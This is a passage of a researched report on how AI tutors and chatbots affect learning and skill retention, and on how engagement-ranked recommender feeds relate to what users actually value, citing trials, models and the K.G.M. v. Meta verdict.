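| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

In relative terms, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Whether it helped or harmed these pupils therefore depends on when one measures their performance. The hints more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores, so practice scores can greatly overstate how effective even a well-designed tutor is. Because the exam came straight after practice, the trial can't show whether the loss lasted.

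When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered pupils' practice scores but did not detectably lower their scores on the matching exam questions, which suggests that pupils were copying answers rather than learning faulty methods. Their most common request was for the answer. Pupils with the hints sent more messages and attempted the problems themselves more often.

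Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the hints wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Pupils' endorsement of a tutor is therefore weak evidence that it helped them, unless they have seen their results without it.

Whether the hints helped also depends on what they are compared with. Pupils who had them did no better in the exam than pupils who used books and notes, but scored about 5 percentage points higher than pupils who used the plain chatbot. The second comparison is the relevant one if pupils would otherwise use an ordinary chatbot at home.

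### Trials in which students learned more

Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with active-learning classes in university physics. Students learned more in less time with the tutor, according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. The result is impressive because active-learning classes are a more demanding comparison than studying alone. But Kestin and colleagues measured immediate gains from a short period of teaching, and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that the trial provides little evidence about retention or semester-long use.

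*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which human tutors supervised the AI. In five UK schools, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked through maths topics online. When a pupil made a mistake, the platform offered a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and a human tutor approved or changed them. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts unchanged or with a tiny edit.

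After help from the supervised AI, LearnLM, 66.2% of pupils answered the first question of the next topic correctly, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The interval for the difference between the AI and human tutors runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better for the AI, so the two may be equally good. Both were much better than written hints at getting pupils to correct the original mistake. The trial can't show how LearnLM would have done unsupervised.

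Contractor and Reyes summarise a larger, eight-week trial in Sierra Leone. The LearnLM Team randomly assigned 48 maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons or to continue as usual. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. This is better evidence of lasting skill than a test taken minutes after practice, although Google was again evaluating its own product.

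Even a general-purpose chatbot can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students who could use AI (mostly ChatGPT with GPT-4o) scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was just short of statistical significance.

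Most of the AI users asked ChatGPT to explain things. The 9% who used it only to do the work submitted much better essays than students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. These students chose how to use it, so they may have differed from the others in motivation. Experiments that randomly assign how learners are steered provide firmer evidence. In four of the six that Contractor and Reyes found, steering learners away from ready-made answers raised later test scores.

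Reviews of this research disagree on the average effect. *LLAMA LIMA* is a review of generative AI in mathematics that Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026) update every two months. The November version covers 37 studies and finds an average gain of 0.52 standard deviations, with larger gains when AI supplements a teacher. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a gain of only 0.14, which was not statistically significant, and some of its studies let students use AI during the test. Strohmaier and colleagues also report that a journal retracted one of the most cited positive reviews in April 2026. Because these averages combine very different products, they are of little use to a school choosing one.

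### What happens over months and years

The longest follow-up, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), is less encouraging. It used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county to compare those who took up AI tools with those who never did. Within about six months, the AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Those who had started at least two years earlier scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam.

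These pupils chose whether to use AI and reported their own starting dates. A pupil who loses interest in school might start copying homework from a chatbot for that reason, and the lost interest could then explain the lower scores. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had almost identical scores beforehand, and that a fall of this size was extremely rare among pupils who didn't use AI. This makes it hard to dismiss the whole result, but the direction of the effect is still easier to believe than its size. About 80% of the AI users finished their homework suspiciously fast, and the losses were concentrated among them. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results to them.

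American records support the same conclusion. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not a problem that requires them to move points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Response times in a separate placement test showed a similar gap, but only when the students were unsupervised.

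Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who would have had a 60% chance of answering correctly, that means a drop to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the researchers didn't observe anyone using AI, but it is hard to think of another change that would affect only the problems students can paste into an AI tool.

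### Adults who learn or work with AI

Adults show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. InfoQ (2026) reports that those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent several minutes composing questions.

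The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Among those with AI, the four who delegated everything finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Both groups are very small, and the programmers chose for themselves how to use the AI.

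An AI assistant can weaken people's unaided performance even when its answers are correct. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems and an assistant based on GPT-5, which already had the correct solutions. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, the researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, against 77% for people who had never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% and skipped more problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Models released since these trials can supply answers just as easily.

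Experienced professionals might also lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who regularly used AI, though not a chatbot, to detect polyps during colonoscopies. Four Polish centres introduced the technology in late 2021, according to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. When doctors there worked without AI, they found an adenoma (a growth that may become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

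This study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. A journal editorial on another colonoscopy study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. It is therefore unclear whether AI caused these doctors to lose skill.

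### When a missing skill is a loss

An exam can show that someone can't do a task alone, but not whether they are worse off for it, which depends on what the skill was for. Liu and colleagues' participants were earning a flat fee online and may never need to divide fractions by hand again. Most of them lost nothing important, if the standard is whether people can still judge and act for themselves.

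Lacking a skill matters less when a person always has the tool, as with a driver who relies on GPS, but people can lose access they expected to keep. An examiner may forbid the tool, an employer may stop paying for it, or a hospital's system may fail during a procedure. If the hospital's system fails, the patient suffers most from the doctor's lost skill, so the doctor being content to rely on AI doesn't settle whether that reliance is harmful.

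Some people want the skill for its own sake. If a man asks a chatbot to teach him Spanish and it translates everything for him, it has failed him, even if he will always have it with him. If he only wants to read a menu, getting hints instead of a translation would be irritating. An assistant can ask which he wants, and a learner could turn a hints-only mode on and off. This mode might help even a motivated learner. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

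People may also need a skill to check an AI system's work. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions partly for this reason, since a programmer who can't find errors can't safely approve AI-written code. This argument was strong for a chatbot that got half its maths problems wrong. It becomes weaker as models improve, and may fail for routine work that software can check more reliably than people can. It will probably hold for longer where the user has to decide what to ask for, because a correct answer doesn't help someone who asked the wrong question.

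Finally, one skill may be necessary for learning another. A pupil who never practises fractions will struggle with algebra, even if she never needs fractions as an adult. This may be why the losses on the Chinese entrance exams took two years to reach their full size. The exams also cover several years of material, including topics pupils studied before they had AI, which could also explain the delay.

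Learners often can't notice these losses. A doctor whose detection rate has fallen can compare it with last year's, but a pupil who never learned to solve equations can't notice a decline, because she never had the skill. Comparing her with her past self wouldn't reveal the loss either, just as it didn't for the child whose reading improved more slowly with an AI tutor.

### Children and later approval

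Adults can usually say whether they want to learn something. A nine-year-old has opinions about this too, but her education will form many of the values by which she later judges it. If a tutor gives her a love of maths, she will probably be glad of it at thirty. If a chatbot does her homework for ten years and she comes to see maths as pointless, she may be just as glad that nobody made her do maths. Her approval at thirty can't show which childhood was better, for the same reason Bob's approval couldn't justify turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Adults can't avoid the problem by leaving her alone, because that would shape her too.

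The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults should protect some choices for children until they are old enough to make them. His argument supports the tutor without anyone having to predict what the girl will value. If she learns algebra at thirteen, she can still leave it to a chatbot at thirty, but if she doesn't, she might need years of study to learn it later. The argument is strongest for skills such as reading and arithmetic, which are useful in almost any life. It doesn't settle how a school should divide a child's time, because time with even an excellent maths tutor leaves less for other skills, such as the violin.

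A child's objections still deserve attention, especially when they concern the method. In the UK trial, 44% of the human tutors' edits to LearnLM's messages adjusted the pace so that pupils wouldn't become exasperated. One tutor described LearnLM asking a child to explain a correct answer, and the child replying, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Sometimes the child will be right, and another question would only make maths seem tedious.

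Teenagers need more say, partly because they will use chatbots whatever their school decides. In the ALEKS data, time spent on word problems fell by 31% among high-school pupils but didn't detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less access to AI on their own. A school could show its older pupils their scores with and without AI, and let them decide how to use AI for some of their work. It could also ask them to find the mistake in a chatbot's flawed solution. A pupil who can't find it isn't yet in a good position to decide how much to rely on the chatbot.

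## Recommender feeds: what people click and what they value

A school can use an exam to check whether a tutor worked, but a company that runs a recommender feed has no equivalent test, so it relies mainly on records of what people click, how long they watch and what they reply to. This is reasonable if people's behaviour shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. But the same people often say afterwards that they wish they had spent the evening differently.

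### How a feed chooses what comes next

Most feeds use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to react to them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

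A ranking system of this type typically gives each reaction a weight, multiplies it by the predicted probability of that reaction and adds up the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A woman has a 20% chance of liking her cousin's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. She has a 5% chance of liking an insulting post about politics but a 6% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 and appears above the photo.

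If a user replies to a post to say how stupid it is, the system records a successful prediction, and engineers use such records to train the next version. Tomorrow she will probably see more posts like it. The system learns much less about posts it never showed her, so the data may contain no sign of an interest she would have loved. People who write posts also notice what gets attention and produce more of it.

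### Two minds and a bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that runs a feed to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the crisps and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and goes on to the next item whenever the current one tempts it. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only when system 1 isn't tempted. The model treats system 2's preferences as what the person really wants.

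Four numbers describe a feed. The average value of an item is v, and W is the value of what the person could have done with the time. After each item there is a probability q that she still has something to gain from more, and a probability p that the item tempts system 1 to continue. On average:

net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she has a use for, and the second covers the items she watches afterwards only because she can't stop. If the net value would be negative, she never opens the app, because that decision is made by system 2.

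Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so each worthwhile video leaves her 1 point better off and each unwanted one leaves her 1 point worse off.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A company that looks only at session length can't tell the second feed from the third, although one is worth four times as much to her as the other. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, it will see engagement rise until she suddenly deletes the app. With p at 0.9, a session would last 14 videos and leave her 4 points worse off, so she is right to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it misreads their behaviour.

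Temptation isn't always bad for the user either. If a change raises p from 0 to 0.5 but also raises v from 2 to 2.5, the net value rises from 5 to 6.5, because she enjoys the worthwhile videos more and watches only one unwanted video on average. A rule against anything hard to put down would block such improvements.

The model assumes that what a person planned to do reflects their interests better than what they do on impulse. That seems right for someone who lies awake scrolling and hates it, but a man who meant to read a report and happily watched football instead may think the plan was wrong. The model also assumes people can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, which is doubtful.

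### Asking people about each post

Milli and colleagues tested engagement ranking against stated preferences, meaning what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 Twitter users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

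The algorithm's selection expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (by 0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about the other side. People still said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The exception was political tweets, where they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The gap between clicks and stated preferences was therefore mainly about politics, and the study gives little evidence that people dislike most of what an algorithm picks for them.

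The researchers also simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were happier and less angry in tone than those in the algorithm's feed. It was also less hostile, but mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and these may have included few civil posts by opponents. Still, the result suggests that giving people what they ask for may please them without making them fairer to others.

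These answers are better evidence of what people value than clicks are, but they fall short of endorsement on reflection. People gave them straight after reading each tweet, without learning how the feed had affected them over months.

### Going back to what one regrets

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used people's own plans as the standard. In 2020 they recruited American adults with Android phones, and 1,933 took part. An app recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists tested two randomly assigned treatments.

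The first was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour people cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. This is evidence of habit formation, in which using something today makes people want to use it more tomorrow.

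The second treatment let people set their own daily limits, which took effect the next day and were mostly hard to override immediately. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to have the limits for three weeks, which suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

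From these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment itself showed a fall of 22 minutes. The rest comes from an economic model in which using the apps less today weakens the habit and so further reduces use in the long run. The 31% is less certain than the 16% because it depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade. It also isn't an estimate of what ranking algorithms do, because it includes web browsing and messages to friends. On the other hand, the experiment took place before short videos spread across most platforms, and the participants were all adults.

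Participants varied widely around this average. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, the three economists estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones.

Under the endorsement criterion, these findings mean that returning to a feed every night is weak evidence of approval. Someone can set a limit at breakfast, resent it at midnight and be glad of it the next morning. But regret doesn't prove harm, and a compulsory cap would spoil evenings that many users fully endorse. The brief suggests separating addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether users would want the feature if they chose in advance. A company could test autoplay by letting users decide each Sunday whether to have it for the coming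 week. If most of those who watch longest with autoplay turn it off, the company shouldn't treat their long sessions as evidence that they value it.

#### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. They became less politically polarized but knew less about the news.

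People wanted money to leave Facebook but felt slightly better without it, so their asking price suggested it was good for them while their reported well-being suggested it was slightly bad. These two measures often disagree, but here leaving also changed the price. After a month away, people valued Facebook less and used it much less. They may have overestimated what they would miss, or the month may have broken a habit, in which case the earlier price partly measured the discomfort of stopping. Neither explanation supports treating the first price as the true value. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself would still count the lost news as a drawback of leaving.

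### Paying for everyone to leave

A person's asking price also depends on what other people do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under three conditions. Real money was at stake, and the researchers promised to deactivate accounts en masse at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students. The table gives average answers from active users.

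| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, when the other participants have also been asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants together, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use something they wish didn't exist because being the only one without it would be worse. If we treat the mass deactivation as a world without TikTok, a student with the average values is $24 worse off using TikTok while others use it than she would be if it didn't exist. Staying off it while others use it would leave her another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. It therefore makes sense for her to join, even though she would prefer that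 nobody had joined.

The students' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, the average amount students would pay to close it down rose to $43. A similar experiment with map apps found that students would still want money to give them up even if everyone else did too, so a general dislike of phones doesn't explain the TikTok result.

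Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who are happy with TikTok may have been more likely to drop out. The students also weren't sure the mass deactivation would happen, and those in the Instagram survey put the chance at about 45%. Such doubt makes it easier to name a price without meaning it, but students who thought the deactivation more likely valued the platforms even less. The exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between $55 and −$24 is large enough to take seriously.

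On the counterfactual account, TikTok benefits a student if the alternative is being the only one without it, and harms her if the alternative is a campus without TikTok. Which comparison matters depends on who is deciding. A father deciding whether to remove the app from his daughter's phone should use the first, since he can't remove it from her friends' phones. The second is more relevant to a regulator, who can change what everyone has. The trap doesn't depend on engagement ranking, though, since a platform that showed posts in chronological order could trap people in the same way if all their friends were on it.

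### What feeds are good for

Nobody could sort through all the videos posted today to find the ten worth watching. A search box helps a man who wants to repair a bicycle gear, but he can't use it to look for a hobby he has never heard of. A chronological feed shows him only accounts he already follows. A recommendation algorithm can detect that people who watch bicycle repairs often like clock repairs too, and recommend something he will enjoy for years.

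This may matter most to people with few like-minded neighbours. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note in their brief that young people can use social media to meet others who share their background or experiences but live far away, which they see as a reason for caution about bans. Enjoyment counts as well. In Milli and colleagues' study, the algorithm's tweets made people angrier than the chronological ones did, but also happier.

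The brief puts the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across all US social media users. It also cites estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. People can use something too much and still be much better off with it. But estimates of this value usually take other people's use as given, so some of it may be what people would pay to avoid being left out. The argument that feeds help people discover new interests doesn't have this weakness, because a new hobby benefits someone whether or not their friends use the same app.

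### No neutral feed

Researchers usually measure an algorithm's effect on people by comparing its feed with a chronological one. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on political attitudes either.

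The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues shows why such null results are hard to interpret. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed it had previously used the chronological feed. Those whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not significantly change either view, partly because they kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

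Switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on which party people identified with, their hostility to the other party or their satisfaction with life. The users it did affect had at some point rejected the default setting, so they may respond to the algorithm differently from other users.

A chronological feed doesn't show what life would be like without the algorithm, partly because writers have learned to produce what the algorithm rewards. Chronological order is also biased towards frequent posters, since someone who posts forty times a day takes up far more of the feed than someone who posts once.

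Researchers can still draw conclusions without a neutral baseline. A platform could compare its feed with several alternatives, such as a chronological feed, a feed built from users' stated preferences and no feed at all. If people slept less with the current feed than with any of the others, the choice of baseline would hardly matter.

### Costs to other people

All four criteria concern only the effects on the person whose behaviour changed. A man whose feed leads him to despise his neighbours may enjoy it, approve of it on reflection and live just as well as before, while his neighbours are harmed. In such cases, judging the feed also requires looking at its effects on others.

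Two recent experiments changed people's feeds to reduce this kind of hostility. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days, which changed how warmly they felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. For six months, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either the normal feed or one of five altered ones. Some promoted constructive posts, for example, and another added reliable news. Taken together, the altered feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100. On the researchers' main index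 of polarization, the effect was only 0.027 standard deviations.

The altered feeds had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, particularly with added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook but rose by about 19 seconds on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. The extension worked only on desktop computers. Changing the feed for everyone could plausibly have a larger effect, because people would also write different posts, but the experiment couldn't test this.

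If these results are right, a feed can be slightly better for society but slightly less pleasant for its users. As with the home energy reports, a company might be justified in offering such a feed but shouldn't present it as help for those users. It would also be influencing their political feelings, which is what critics dislike about existing feeds. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, but a platform that made the same change for a billion people without telling them would give them good reason to complain, even if they became kinder to one another. Telling them and letting them opt out would be more respectful, although the angriest users would probably opt out first.

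### K.G.M. v. Meta

Courts have started to consider whether the design of these products harmed particular people. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The plaintiff was a young woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted as a child. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's brief, hers was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, out of thousands.

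A plaintiff claiming negligence in California must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that she suffered harm, and that the failure was a substantial factor in causing it. She doesn't have to show that anyone meant to hurt her. This standard is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation as carelessness than to the views that require intent. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, which is one reason these cases focus on design.

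The third part raises the problem of the two video feeds again. California's standard jury instructions include an optional sentence saying that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A strict reading would let each company blame the other's app. But courts can leave the sentence out when either of two causes would have been enough alone, so they can already avoid concluding that neither feed did any harm.

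The verdict concerned one person who started young, so it is weak evidence about the average user. An experiment that found no average effect on adults wouldn't show that the jury was wrong about her, because a product can be harmless or enjoyable for most people and still be carelessly designed for a child who can't stop using it.

In June, a judge rejected Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and so did YouTube (Twin Cities News Talk, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). An appeal court could still reverse the decision.

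A second test trial in Los Angeles was due in the autumn, with Meta and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as defendants. Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Settlements spare both sides the risk of losing, but they mean no jury decides whether the design caused the harm.
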